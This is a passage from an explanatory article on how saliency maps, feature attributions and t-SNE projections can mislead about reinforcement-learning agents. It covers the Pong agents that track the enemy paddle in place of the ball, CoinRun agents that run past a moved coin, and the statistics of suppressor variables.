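The control group makes this result persuasive, because the two kinds of agent differed only in whether their hints were informative. In some frames the ball was bright along with the hint pixels, so the agents may also have learned a little about the game. Giving a trained agent wrong hints would have shown whether it followed them and how much it had learned.

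Greydanus and colleagues also checked whether the maps help people who are not experts. They had 31 students at Oregon State University watch two Breakout agents, one with true hints (the "overfit" agent) and one control. The students first saw plain videos and then the same videos with saliency maps. After each pair they had to pick the agent with the more robust strategy:

| | Can't tell | Overfit agent | Control agent |
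|---|---|---|---|
| Plain videos | 5 (16.1%) | 15 (48.4%) | 11 (35.5%) |
| Videos with maps | 5 (16.1%) | 8 (25.8%) | 18 (58.1%) |

Without the maps, more students picked the wrong agent than the right one. The students also had to name the visual information each agent mainly used. For the overfit agent, 21 chose the ball after the plain videos, and 21 chose the hint pixels after seeing the maps. But every student saw the maps second, so some of the improvement may have come from watching the agents twice. A group that watched the plain videos both times would have shown how much.

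The hint pixels also made the viewer's job easy. They are in a part of the screen where nothing happens in the game, so any brightness there is suspicious. An agent also has only one use for them, while most objects in a game have several possible uses.

### An untested reading of a Pong agent

In Pong, the agent controls the paddle on the right and plays against a built-in opponent, usually called the enemy, on the left. Each side scores when the ball gets past the other's paddle. Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent from reward in the normal way. It beat the enemy over 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the enemy could not return. After watching it play, they thought it lured the enemy to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

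They changed their minds after seeing the saliency maps. As the ball approached, the maps highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. They reasoned that the ball and the opponent move deterministically, so the agent had learned a precise series of actions that wins the point and had little need to track either. After the agent played the kill shot, the highlighting moved to the ball. They took this as evidence that the agent had overfitted to its opponent.

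This may be right, but no intervention tested it, and the maps are compatible with other explanations. The agent has a memory, and the map is made by blurring only the current frame. An agent that worked out the ball's landing point several frames ago no longer needs to see the ball, so the ball would be dark on its map too. The blur also spreads several pixels from its centre, so when the ball is about to reach the paddle, blurring the paddle blurs the ball as well, and some of the brightness on the paddle may be due to the ball. Beylier and colleagues warn of a similar problem in their own Pong maps, where the saliency of the agent's paddle may count towards the score display when the paddle is near the top of the screen.

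Moving the ball partway through its approach would be a good test of whether an agent follows it, because an agent replaying a fixed series of actions would still go to the old landing point. A cruder test is to make the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action, which disrupts any fixed series. Blüml and colleagues evaluated their agents with a 25% chance of this at every step, and several still won by 18 to 20 points. So an agent can play Pong very well without a memorised routine, although this does not show what the earlier agent was doing.

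Greydanus and colleagues also left their other interpretations untested. They could not tell from watching their Space Invaders agent whether it picked out individual targets or sprayed shots at dense groups. The maps highlighted one alien before the agent shot it, so they concluded that it was aiming. A simple check would have been to delete the highlighted alien and see whether the ship went after another one.

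The agents that Greydanus and colleagues trained played Ms. Pacman badly. In a map of one of these agents, the corridors were bright but the ghosts and Ms. Pacman were dark, apparently because the agents used the emptied corridors to track their own position. This prompted the researchers to check the rewards, and they noticed that the agent received zero for being caught by a ghost. This is true of the game whether or not the map was accurate, but to confirm that it explained the bad play, they would have had to add a penalty and retrain the agents.

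### An opponent that gives the ball away

Maps of other Pong agents look more reassuring. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that the ball and both paddles were bright in the maps for agents trained with PPO or DQN. A sensible player would look at all three, since it has to reach the ball and get it past the opponent.

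Delfosse and colleagues discovered that something was wrong by building a Successive Concept Bottleneck agent, or SCoBot, which makes decisions in stages that a person can inspect. It starts with a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, which the researchers took from the game's memory. It then calculates quantities from a fixed set, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one. Finally, a decision tree picks an action by comparing these quantities with thresholds. The tree is a copy of a small neural network that learns this last stage first. All information has to pass through the named quantities, which form the "bottleneck", so anyone can follow the path through the tree for a given frame. In Pong, these agents won by 17.2 points on average, compared with 16.4 for ordinary deep networks trained with the same algorithm.

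In an example frame, the tree chose its action from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues found that the enemy paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay, so its height roughly indicates the ball's. They sampled every tenth frame from 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 0.996 between the two heights. The correlation is presumably a bit lower in a strong agent's games, because the agent keeps getting the ball past the enemy.

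The enemy's height is therefore a good substitute for the ball's. A paddle is 16 pixels high, so an agent can return the ball if its estimate of the ball's height is off by no more than about 8 pixels. The enemy's height may even be more reliable, because the ball flickers on the Atari.

To check whether the deep agents used this shortcut too, Delfosse and colleagues made the enemy invisible, though it still moved and hit the ball. Both the SCoBots and the deep agents dropped to about the level of random play. The deep agent shown in their example couldn't return the ball, even though the ball was still visible.

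Agents can learn to play Pong well without seeing the enemy. When Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots without the enemy on their list of objects, the agents won by 17.5 points in the normal game and could also play with the enemy hidden. They won by hitting steep shots, which the enemy has trouble reaching. Giving agents an extra reward for keeping their paddle level with the ball also produced agents that did not rely on the enemy. The original agents therefore did not need the shortcut, but ordinary training gave them no reason to avoid it.

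### Freezing the enemy

Hiding the enemy paddle is not a conclusive test, since an agent never sees a Pong screen with only one paddle in normal training. An agent that follows the ball might still fail because the missing paddle disturbs its network in some unrelated way.

A variation called LazyEnemy, from *HackAtari* (2024), a collection of modified Atari games, avoids most of this problem. Blüml and colleagues explain how it works. In the normal game, the enemy moves down if the ball is below its paddle and up if the ball is above. To change this, they edit the game's memory as it runs:

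1. They find the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed.
2. At each step they check its sign. A positive value means that the ball is moving right, towards the agent.
3. While it is positive, they overwrite the enemy's height with its previous value, which cancels any move the enemy was about to make.
4. When the agent returns the ball, the speed becomes negative. They stop overwriting, and the enemy chases the ball as usual.

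The enemy therefore stands still after each of its shots, when the agent has to predict where the ball is going. Its paddle stays on the screen and looks the same, and the ball moves normally. The game should also be slightly easier, because the enemy has less time to get into position.

Freezing the enemy still shows the agent frames that were rare in training, in which the ball is low and the enemy is high. No test could avoid this, because separating the two explanations requires putting the ball and the enemy in different places. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

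| Explanation | Enemy hidden | Enemy frozen as the ball approaches |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows the ball and uses the enemy's position to aim | Returns the ball but aims worse | Returns the ball and scores at least as well |
| The agent uses the enemy's height in place of the ball's | Misses | Goes to the enemy's height and usually misses |
| The agent follows the ball but breaks down if an object is missing | Misses | Returns the ball |

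Blüml and colleagues tested agents trained with six algorithms on the normal game. Most of the algorithms are relatives of DQN. A score is the agent's points minus the enemy's, so it runs from −21 to 21. To compare games with different scoring, they calculate the change relative to random play:

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

where M is the player's score and R the score of random play in the normal game, and M′ and R′ are the same for the variation. In Pong, random play scores −20.6 in both versions, which gives these results:

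| Player | Normal Pong | LazyEnemy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily, as the shortcut explanation predicts. An agent that broke down only when an object was missing should have coped. Blüml and colleagues report only the scores. A record of where the paddles went would strengthen the evidence, because the shortcut explanation predicts that the agents would make the specific mistake of moving to the enemy's height.

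IMPALA is the exception, and its small drop is within the margin of error. Its agent was weaker than most in the normal game but apparently did not depend on the enemy to find the ball. Blüml and colleagues suggest that features of the algorithm might explain this, such as how it collects experience and corrects for outdated data, but they do not test them. The network might also matter, but they describe their PPO network inconsistently, once as the standard type and once as modelled on IMPALA's. If the second description is correct, the network type can't be the whole explanation, because PPO's score collapsed.

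The way the screen is presented also makes a difference. Blüml and colleagues tested PPO agents that received simplified images showing only the objects. With two versions of these images, the agents scored 18 and 19 in the normal game and 12 in LazyEnemy, so they did worse but still won comfortably.

The human players' 55% improvement is a gain of only three points from a very low base, and the margins of error overlap. The players were beginners who lost badly in both versions, and in LazyEnemy they scored about as well as the failing agents. The comparison supports the claim that LazyEnemy is no harder than normal Pong, but it does not show that people play it well.

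### Which objects matter and how the agent uses them

Two invented agents show why maps made by removing objects could not have revealed the shortcut. One moves its paddle to the ball's height, and the other to the enemy's height. Both stand still if either the ball or the enemy is missing. In this simplified example, the enemy is always exactly level with the ball.

In normal play, the two agents make identical moves. Painting out either the ball or the enemy makes both agents stop, so their object-removal maps are identical in every frame, with the ball and the enemy both bright. Hiding the enemy for a whole game doesn't distinguish them either. But if the ball is at height 150 and the enemy at height 60, one agent goes to the ball's height and the other to the enemy's.

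A removal map gives only one number for each object. To find out how an agent uses an object, a researcher has to move that object, keep everything else in place, and see how the action changes. In normal Pong the ball and the enemy move together, so more maps from normal games would not help, however accurate.

Delfosse and colleagues argue that their results call into question the "faithfulness and granularity" of importance maps. The criticism of granularity seems right, since a map of objects leaves out the relations between them. The case against faithfulness is weaker, because the maps highlighted the enemy's paddle and the agents did depend on it. The mistake was in viewers' explanation that the agent looked at the enemy in order to beat it.

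The hint pixels left no room for this mistake. An agent could use them only to copy the answer, so showing that they mattered was nearly the same as showing how the agent used them. But an agent can use the enemy's paddle legitimately or illegitimately, and the paddle is equally bright in the visualisation either way.

A decision tree does show how an agent uses an object, at least when the agent chooses its actions with that tree. It is less useful when nobody knows in advance which quantities to include. For example, Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that their lists of objects do not capture the maze in Ms. Pacman. The Pong tree was also hard to interpret, because a rule about the distance between the paddles makes no sense until one knows how the enemy moves. The deep agents are separate networks, so the tree could only suggest what they were doing, and the evidence about them came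 from changing the game.

### Easier versions of other games

Blüml and colleagues applied the same approach to 17 Atari games with 32 variations, most of which they designed to be easier than the original or to change only its appearance. They trained or obtained agents for each algorithm, with 200 million frames of practice on the normal game, and gave them no practice on the variations. Each score summarises 30 games. Some of the most striking results are:

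| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball turned red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

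When the cars in Freeway have stopped, the chicken only has to walk up the screen, but the DQN agent never got it across. IMPALA's score fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 variations that people also played, and Blüml and colleagues report even larger drops for the other algorithms. Across all the variations, IMPALA still scored above expert human players on average because it had started so far ahead. The SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, at about 20%.

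Not every change hurt the agents. When the flying enemies in the shooting game StarGunner stopped moving, the DQN agent's score rose from about 59,000 to 235,000.

A large drop also does not always mean that an agent used a shortcut like the one in Pong. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb up and rescue a baby kangaroo, but Delfosse and colleagues point out that staying at the bottom and punching monkeys earns more points. An agent that learned to do this was doing what the rewards encouraged. Removing the monkeys removes its source of points, and a score of zero then shows that it never learned to climb, not that it misunderstood what was on the screen.

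Blüml and colleagues' Breakout results also complicate Beylier and colleagues' finding that DQN agents, unlike PPO agents, depend on the colour of the bricks. When Blüml and colleagues turned all the bricks red, their PPO and DQN agents both did fine, and the DQN agent scored 144, compared with 123 before. Whether a DQN agent depends on the bricks' appearance may vary with the colour chosen or with details of training.

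To check that the variations were no harder, Blüml and colleagues recruited players online. They kept 128 of the 160 people who finished the study, excluding those who had stopped playing or had technical trouble. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the normal version for 15 minutes, and finally one variation for 15 minutes. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pacman, where it changed the maze.

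The design somewhat favours the human players. They always played the variation last, after up to half an hour of practice. The example instructions, for Freeway, also told players beforehand that all the cars would be stopped, but the agents got no such warning. With 128 people spread over 15 games, the averages for individual games are imprecise. The argument about shortcuts only needs the more modest claim that the variations are not harder, which these problems affect less than the claim that people adapt to changes far better than agents do.

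Each agent in these results learned a single Atari game under fixed rules. In Pong, the enemy followed the ball throughout training, so relying on the enemy never hurt the agent's performance. Agents that train on many versions of a game, or on many games, would meet situations where a shortcut like this fails, and we cannot tell from the scores reported here whether they would still learn it. Blüml and colleagues also warn that researchers may start to tune their agents to these particular variations, which would make the tests less informative.

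Researchers are still using the tests. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on 13 Atari games, including Pong, and evaluated them on HackAtari's variations. *JAXtari* (2026), a set of Atari games designed to be easy to modify, includes LazyEnemy and a version of Pong in which the enemy moves randomly. In LazyEnemy, the enemy stops following the ball only while the ball is approaching the agent, whereas a randomly moving enemy would not follow it at any point in the rally.

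## CoinRun: the map credits the coin, but the agent ignores a moved coin

In Pong, the enemy's paddle followed the ball throughout training, so an agent could rely on either. CoinRun contains a similar pair, the coin and the end of the level. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced this platform game to measure how well agents handle levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left of each level and tries to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching a fixed or moving obstacle on the way ends the level. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. A program generates every level from a seed number, so researchers can produce as many different levels as they like.

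In 2020, Jacob Hilton and four colleagues published an analysis of a CoinRun agent they had trained with PPO for about two billion steps. The agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel colour image and has no memory. This version of the game shows the character's horizontal and vertical speed through the shades of two small squares in the top left corner. Five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the image, and three further layers turn it into nine numbers for the policy and one for the value function. Since the coin is the only reward, the value function in effect estimates the probability that the agent will finish the level, discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step. The trained agent failed fewer than 1% of levels.

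### Object features in a hidden layer

Hilton and colleagues applied attribution to the network's third convolutional layer instead of to the pixels. This layer has 32 channels, each of which records how strongly some visual pattern is present at each position on the screen. Write A(x) for the layer's activations on a frame x, and F for the rest of the network up to the value output, so that V(x) = F(A(x)). They used integrated gradients, one of the methods mentioned earlier whose scores have to add up:

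attribution(x) = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

The calculation scales all the activations up together, from zero at α = 0 to their actual levels at α = 1. For each activation, it averages the slope of the value along the way and multiplies that average by the activation to get a score. Hilton and colleagues approximated the average by taking the slope at ten points. The scores sum to V(x) − F(0), so each one is a share of the difference between the predicted chance of success and a baseline. They describe positive scores as good news and negative scores as bad news.

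Thirty-two scores at every position are too many to take in, so they compressed the channels with non-negative matrix factorisation. They collected the scores from a few thousand frames in a matrix M, with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each channel, and approximated it as

M ≈ WH

where W and H have no negative entries. Each row of H is a direction, or weighted combination of channels, and W records how strongly each direction appears at each position. Because the method cannot handle negative numbers, they separated the positive and negative scores and stacked them as extra rows. To find out what a direction stood for, they looked at the patches of the game where it was strongest and wrote a label by hand, such as "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" or "enemy moving left". Most directions consisted almost entirely of a single channel.

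In the finished maps, each feature has its own colour. The maps usually showed coins raising the network's estimated chance of success and obstacles lowering it. They also helped explain some of the network's mistakes. For example, this estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step, apparently because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as a coin. A viewer could easily conclude that the agent recognises the coin and is trying to get it.

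### Removing the buzzsaw feature

Hilton and colleagues tested two of their features by editing the network's weights. To remove a direction v, they multiplied the weights leading into the next layer by

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

which deletes the part of the activity that lies along v and keeps the rest. As v was close to a single channel, this was much like disconnecting that channel. They then ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had hit when it failed. The table gives the percentage of all levels that ended in each way.

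| Network and game | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Without the buzzsaw feature, the agent hit buzzsaws about 34 times as often and did no worse at anything else. This is strong evidence that the feature's label is correct. It also shows that the agent used the feature to choose its actions. The researchers had found the feature by studying the value function, but the policy shares the same layer. The edit for left-moving enemies was a little less precise, since collisions with right-moving enemies also increased, perhaps partly because enemies can turn round.

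For the last row of the table, the researchers kept the buzzsaws in the game but made them invisible, and the original agent hit one in 32.20% of levels. The edit caused only about 39% as many extra failures as making the buzzsaws invisible. Repeating the procedure raised this to around 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered. So the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the labelled feature did not capture. Hiding the buzzsaws is also a fairer comparison than hiding the enemy in Pong, because a CoinRun screen with no buzzsaw in view is normal.

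Hilton and colleagues did not report an edit that removed the coin feature. Such an edit might not have revealed much in the ordinary game, because an agent that keeps moving right will run into the coin whether or not it can detect it.

### Training levels and the diversity hypothesis

The researchers found these features only in networks trained on many levels. When they trained an agent on a fixed set of 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly as it played, as if the network had memorised how many steps remained, and its features picked out irrelevant objects in the background. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, that a network will usually develop features people can understand if its training is varied enough, and will not otherwise. The variety has to match the kind of feature, so a network needs levels with different arrangements of objects to learn to detect objects. Without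 this variety, a network can memorise its training levels instead of learning general features. The researchers were less sure that varied training is enough to produce understandable features, since a feature also has to be useful for the task.

To test the hypothesis, they trained two networks for each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers then scored eight features of each network for how consistently they focused on the same objects and whether their effect on the value function made sense. Averaging the published scores gives these figures for five of the seven:

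| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is clear, but the scoring was subjective. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher gave a score of 52.5% and the other gave 8.75%. The researchers were not told how many levels each network was trained on but could sometimes guess, and they stopped scoring once they thought the trend was obvious. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

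If the hypothesis is right, it is also a reason to doubt the coin feature. The positions of buzzsaws and enemies varied between levels, so the agent had to detect them wherever they appeared. But the coin was always at the end of the level, so nothing in training required the network to distinguish the two, however many levels it saw.

### Moving the coin

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They collected it only when they happened to run into it.

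The 2022 version of the paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave this kind of failure the name that most researchers now use. An agent's goal misgeneralises if the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as though it were pursuing a different goal from the one it was trained on. Koch and colleagues use "goal" to mean a description that helps predict what the agent will do, and they do not assume that the network explicitly represents the goal.

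These agents were not the one in Hilton's maps, so the group also tested the network that Hilton and colleagues had published. jbkjr (Jack Koch's username) and Langosco (2021) report in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum version of the paper, that this network also ignored the coin and went to the end of the level unless it hit the coin by accident.

Such accidents are common. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the usual way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. With so many levels, the gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance, but it may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. In one example, the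 agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

A better comparison uses the same agent and makes the coin invisible. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports this comparison for agents trained with a different algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory. Averaged over ten training runs, the agents earned almost the same reward whether or not they could see the coin. If they had been steering towards it, hiding it should have lowered their reward.

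Agents can learn to go after the coin if its position varies in training. Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed at random 0%, 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time, then tested them all with randomly placed coins. The more often the coin had moved in training, the less often the agents ran past it to the end. adamShimi, a commenter on the forum version, read the graph as showing that 2% was enough to cut these failures to about a third. adamShimi also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the percentage rose, and suggested that they might have learned that running right was not enough without learning to do anything better. Shah and colleagues instead varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level, and agents trained with it anywhere in the last fifth went on to find it anywhere in the level.

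When two cues that appeared together in training are separated, an agent's behaviour also depends on what the cues are. In another of Koch and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow gem in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rated how strongly agents pursued objects with particular colours and shapes. Some features had more influence than others, and agents trained on one goal and then another were still attracted to a feature that only the first goal had. Knowing the final training game may therefore not be enough to predict which cue an agent will follow.

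### Two features that always appear together

Hilton and colleagues had already described how their maps could mislead. Some scores had an unexpected sign. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature had a positive score at one position and a negative score at the next. Their best guess was collinearity, meaning that two features vary together so closely that the data cannot separate their effects. In CoinRun, a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. If the estimated chance of success should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could reach that total by adding 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or by adding 3 for the coin and subtracting 1 for the wall.

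In symbols, let c be 1 if a coin is in view and 0 otherwise, let w be the same for the wall, and suppose that the network adds

ac + bw

to the value. If c and w are always equal in training, only the sum a + b affects the prediction. So a = 1 and b = 1 fits the training data, but so does a = 3 and b = −1, or a = 0 and b = 2. Integrated gradients, starting from zero, would give the coin a score of a and the wall a score of b. In the second case, the wall would appear on the map as bad news, although an agent that can see it has nearly finished the level.

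In this simple model, the map would be right about a moved coin, which would raise the value by *a* points. But a network can also combine the two features. Suppose it adds 2cw, which is 2 points if both are in view and nothing otherwise. As α scales both features from 0 to 1, the slope with respect to c is 2α, which averages 1, and the same is true for w. Integrated gradients therefore gives 1 to the coin and 1 to the wall, as it would for c + w. A coin away from the wall adds 1 point in the c + w network and nothing in the 2cw network, but we couldn't tell the two networks apart from any map drawn from ordinary levels.

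Some evidence suggests that the real network combined the two in a similar way. The background shape that it misidentified as a coin was next to a wall. When jbkjr and Langosco ran Hilton's tools on levels with moved coins, the coin generally lost its positive score. They repeated the factorisation on these levels and no longer found a single clear coin feature. Coins appeared in several features, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground, which suggested to them that how the network detected coins depended on the surroundings.

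Statisticians know a related problem from linear models. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, consider a model that has to recover a signal z, which is either 1 or −1, from two measurements:

x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η

where η is noise. The second measurement contains no information about z, but subtracting it from the first removes the noise, so the best weights are 1 and −1. If z is 1 and η is 0.4, the model computes 1.4 − 0.4 = 1. A variable like x₂ is called a suppressor. Wilming and colleagues derived what several popular attribution methods do with a slightly more general version of this problem, and most of them gave the suppressor some importance. *Explainable AI needs formalization*, a 2024 paper, lists a number of such methods, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) traces the problem to the fact that x₁ depends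 on both the signal and the noise. Once x₁ is known, x₂ does say something about z.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the map is for. Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the prediction target, and x₂ is not. But the model uses x₂, so a map that gave it no importance would misrepresent the model. A viewer is wrong to take the score as evidence that x₂ is a sign of z, or that the agent's goal is to reach the coin.

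One method that Wilming and colleagues examined does give the suppressor a score of zero, because it measures how each input varies with the model's output, and x₂ doesn't vary with it. This method would not help in CoinRun, because the coin and the wall come into view together. They would vary with the value function equally, whichever of them the network used. To find out which it used, someone has to move one of them.

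### Predicting success and choosing actions

Hilton's maps also explained the value function, which in PPO helps to train the policy but does not choose the agent's actions. A coin in view could correctly raise the estimated chance of success while the policy kept moving the agent right.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) uses two small examples to show how much a feature's contribution to expected value can differ from its effect on behaviour. Shapley values divide a total among features by averaging what each feature adds over every order in which the features could become known. In the first example, an agent on a small grid should always move north. Its position has two coordinates, x and y, and moving north is worth 8 in the two lower squares and 9 in the two upper ones. With no information about the agent's position, the expected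 value is 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces the expected value to 8, whether or not x is already known, so y gets a score of −0.5. But the agent moves north whether or not it knows y, so y has no effect on its behaviour or its reward.

The second example shows the opposite error. An agent plays noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game is a draw and every position has a value of zero. The value function therefore gives every square a score of zero, even when the opponent has two in a row and the agent must block. A map of the value function would leave those two squares blank, although they determine the agent's move.

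A map of the policy avoids these problems, but it can highlight features that don't affect how well the agent does. Beechey and colleagues imagine an agent that turns left at a junction if it sees a road sign and right if it does not, when both routes are equally short. The sign explains the turn but has no effect on the agent's performance. Their longer paper, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025), therefore distinguishes explanations of behaviour, outcomes and predictions. Hilton's maps explain predictions, so a viewer who sees the coin light up and concludes that the agent is heading for it has mistaken an explanation of a prediction for one of behaviour.

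Koch and colleagues checked their own agent's value function and policy separately. They compared the value estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also drew gradient maps, which highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. They say the maps alone could not rule out that the coin had some importance too. This agent's value function had therefore also failed to learn that the coin was what mattered, so the gap between value and policy cannot be the whole explanation.

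An experiment by Koch and colleagues showed that the policy did not follow the value function. They made the end wall permeable, so that the character could walk through it. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin would normally be, so an agent following the value function should have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going. Koch and colleagues conclude that the value function had learned to favour the wall and the policy had learned to move right, and that neither had learned to favour the coin. The space beyond the wall is off-distribution, so the value estimates there are not very reliable, but the agent clearly failed to stop.

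This may also be why the interpretation of the buzzsaw held up better than that of the coin. An agent has to time its jumps to the buzzsaws' positions, so the policy had to learn to use those positions during training, but it could ignore the coin's position and still finish nearly every level.

### Hilton's reply

A user named Jacob_Hilton posted a detailed reply under the forum version of the paper. He is evidently the Hilton who led the original analysis, since jbkjr and Langosco thank him for help with the tools. He accepts the main result and writes that there is "no doubt" that the agent is best described as trying to get to the end of the level. His objections concern the paper's findings from applying his tools to the altered game.

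First, CoinRun has two versions. Hilton's network was trained on the original, but the levels with moved coins came from a later version in the Procgen collection of games, which lacks the grey squares that show the character's speed. So the game was less familiar to the network than jbkjr and Langosco had realised. The missing squares could matter for the coin feature in particular, because Hilton and colleagues had noticed in the original analysis that it also responded strongly to the horizontal speed square when the agent was moving right at full speed. Removing that square could therefore weaken the feature's response wherever the coin is.

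Hilton also notes that jbkjr and Langosco used the altered game both to choose the feature directions and to calculate the scores. Factorisation keeps the directions that account for most of the attribution. If the coin direction's effect on the value function had weakened but not disappeared, the procedure might still have dropped it, and the coin would have vanished from the map.

He adds that the example patches can make a feature look more specific than it is. They show only the most extreme cases, so a feature that gives coins a small weight may still have a coin in most of its examples. One feature in his maps had buzzsaws in every example but often responded to platforms without buzzsaws. This makes the mixed features in the altered game harder to interpret, and it is also a reason to be cautious about the original label "coin".

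These points weaken the evidence about how the network detects coins, including the suggestion that detection depends on the surroundings, but they affect the evidence about behaviour less. The test of Hilton's own network changed both the coin's position and the version of the game. The network still reached the end of the level, so it could still navigate without the speed squares. Koch and colleagues trained their agents on the Procgen version, so in their test only the coin had moved. The comparison of value estimates with and without a coin does not use feature directions, although it concerns their network, not Hilton's.

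To settle the open question, Hilton also suggests keeping the feature directions from the ordinary game fixed and recalculating the scores on levels with moved coins. If the coin's score was still lower, researchers could check whether the coin direction was less active, which would mean that the early layers were worse at detecting a coin away from the wall, or whether it was just as active but had less effect on the value function. He expected a mixture of both.

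## Atari and maze agents: what t-SNE clusters do and do not show

Hilton and colleagues looked inside the CoinRun network but drew their results over the game screen. A projection plots only the hidden states. Several well-known projections of game-playing agents were made with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding). *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced the method as a way to give each data point a location on a two- or three-dimensional map. Unlike PCA, which views the data from a fixed direction, t-SNE moves the points around until most of each hidden state's neighbours are also its neighbours on the map.

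### How t-SNE makes a map

Take n recorded hidden states, x₁ to xₙ. For each one, t-SNE converts the distances to all the others into probabilities:

P(j|i) = exp(−‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xₖ − xᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over every point except i. Near neighbours get most of the probability and distant points get almost none. Each point has its own width, σᵢ, which controls how fast the probability falls with distance. The user sets one number, the perplexity, and t-SNE finds the σᵢ that makes the entropy of the probabilities around point i equal to log₂ of that number. A point with exactly 30 equally likely neighbours has a perplexity of 30, so the setting is roughly the number of neighbours that get substantial probability. The algorithm then combines the two conditional probabilities for each pair into a single value, Pᵢⱼ = (P(i|j) + P(j|i)) / 2n.

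Next, every hidden state gets a position y on the map, usually a random one to begin with. Closeness on the map has a different formula:

Qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

where the sum covers all pairs. This is a t-distribution (the t in the name), and it has a much heavier tail than the bell curve in the first formula. Van der Maaten and Hinton wanted to stop points from crowding together in the middle of the map, where two dimensions offer far less room than hundreds.

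The heavy tail also stretches distances. If we ignore the normalising sums and set 2σ² = 1, two points with a weight of 0.1 are about 1.5 apart in the original space, and two with a weight of 0.01 are about 2.1 apart. To have the same weights on the map, the pairs must be 3 and about 10 apart. The second distance is about 40% larger than the first in the original space, but more than three times as large on the map.

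Finally, t-SNE shifts the points step by step to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of values:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ / Qᵢⱼ)

This loss is asymmetric. Separating two neighbours, so that P is 0.1 and Q only 0.01, adds 0.1 × ln 10 = 0.23 to the loss. Placing two unrelated points too close together, with P at 0.01 and Q at 0.1, contributes a term of −0.02. This second error increases the loss only because the Q values must sum to 1, so a larger Q for one pair leaves less for the others. t-SNE therefore prioritises keeping close neighbours together over preserving almost anything else.

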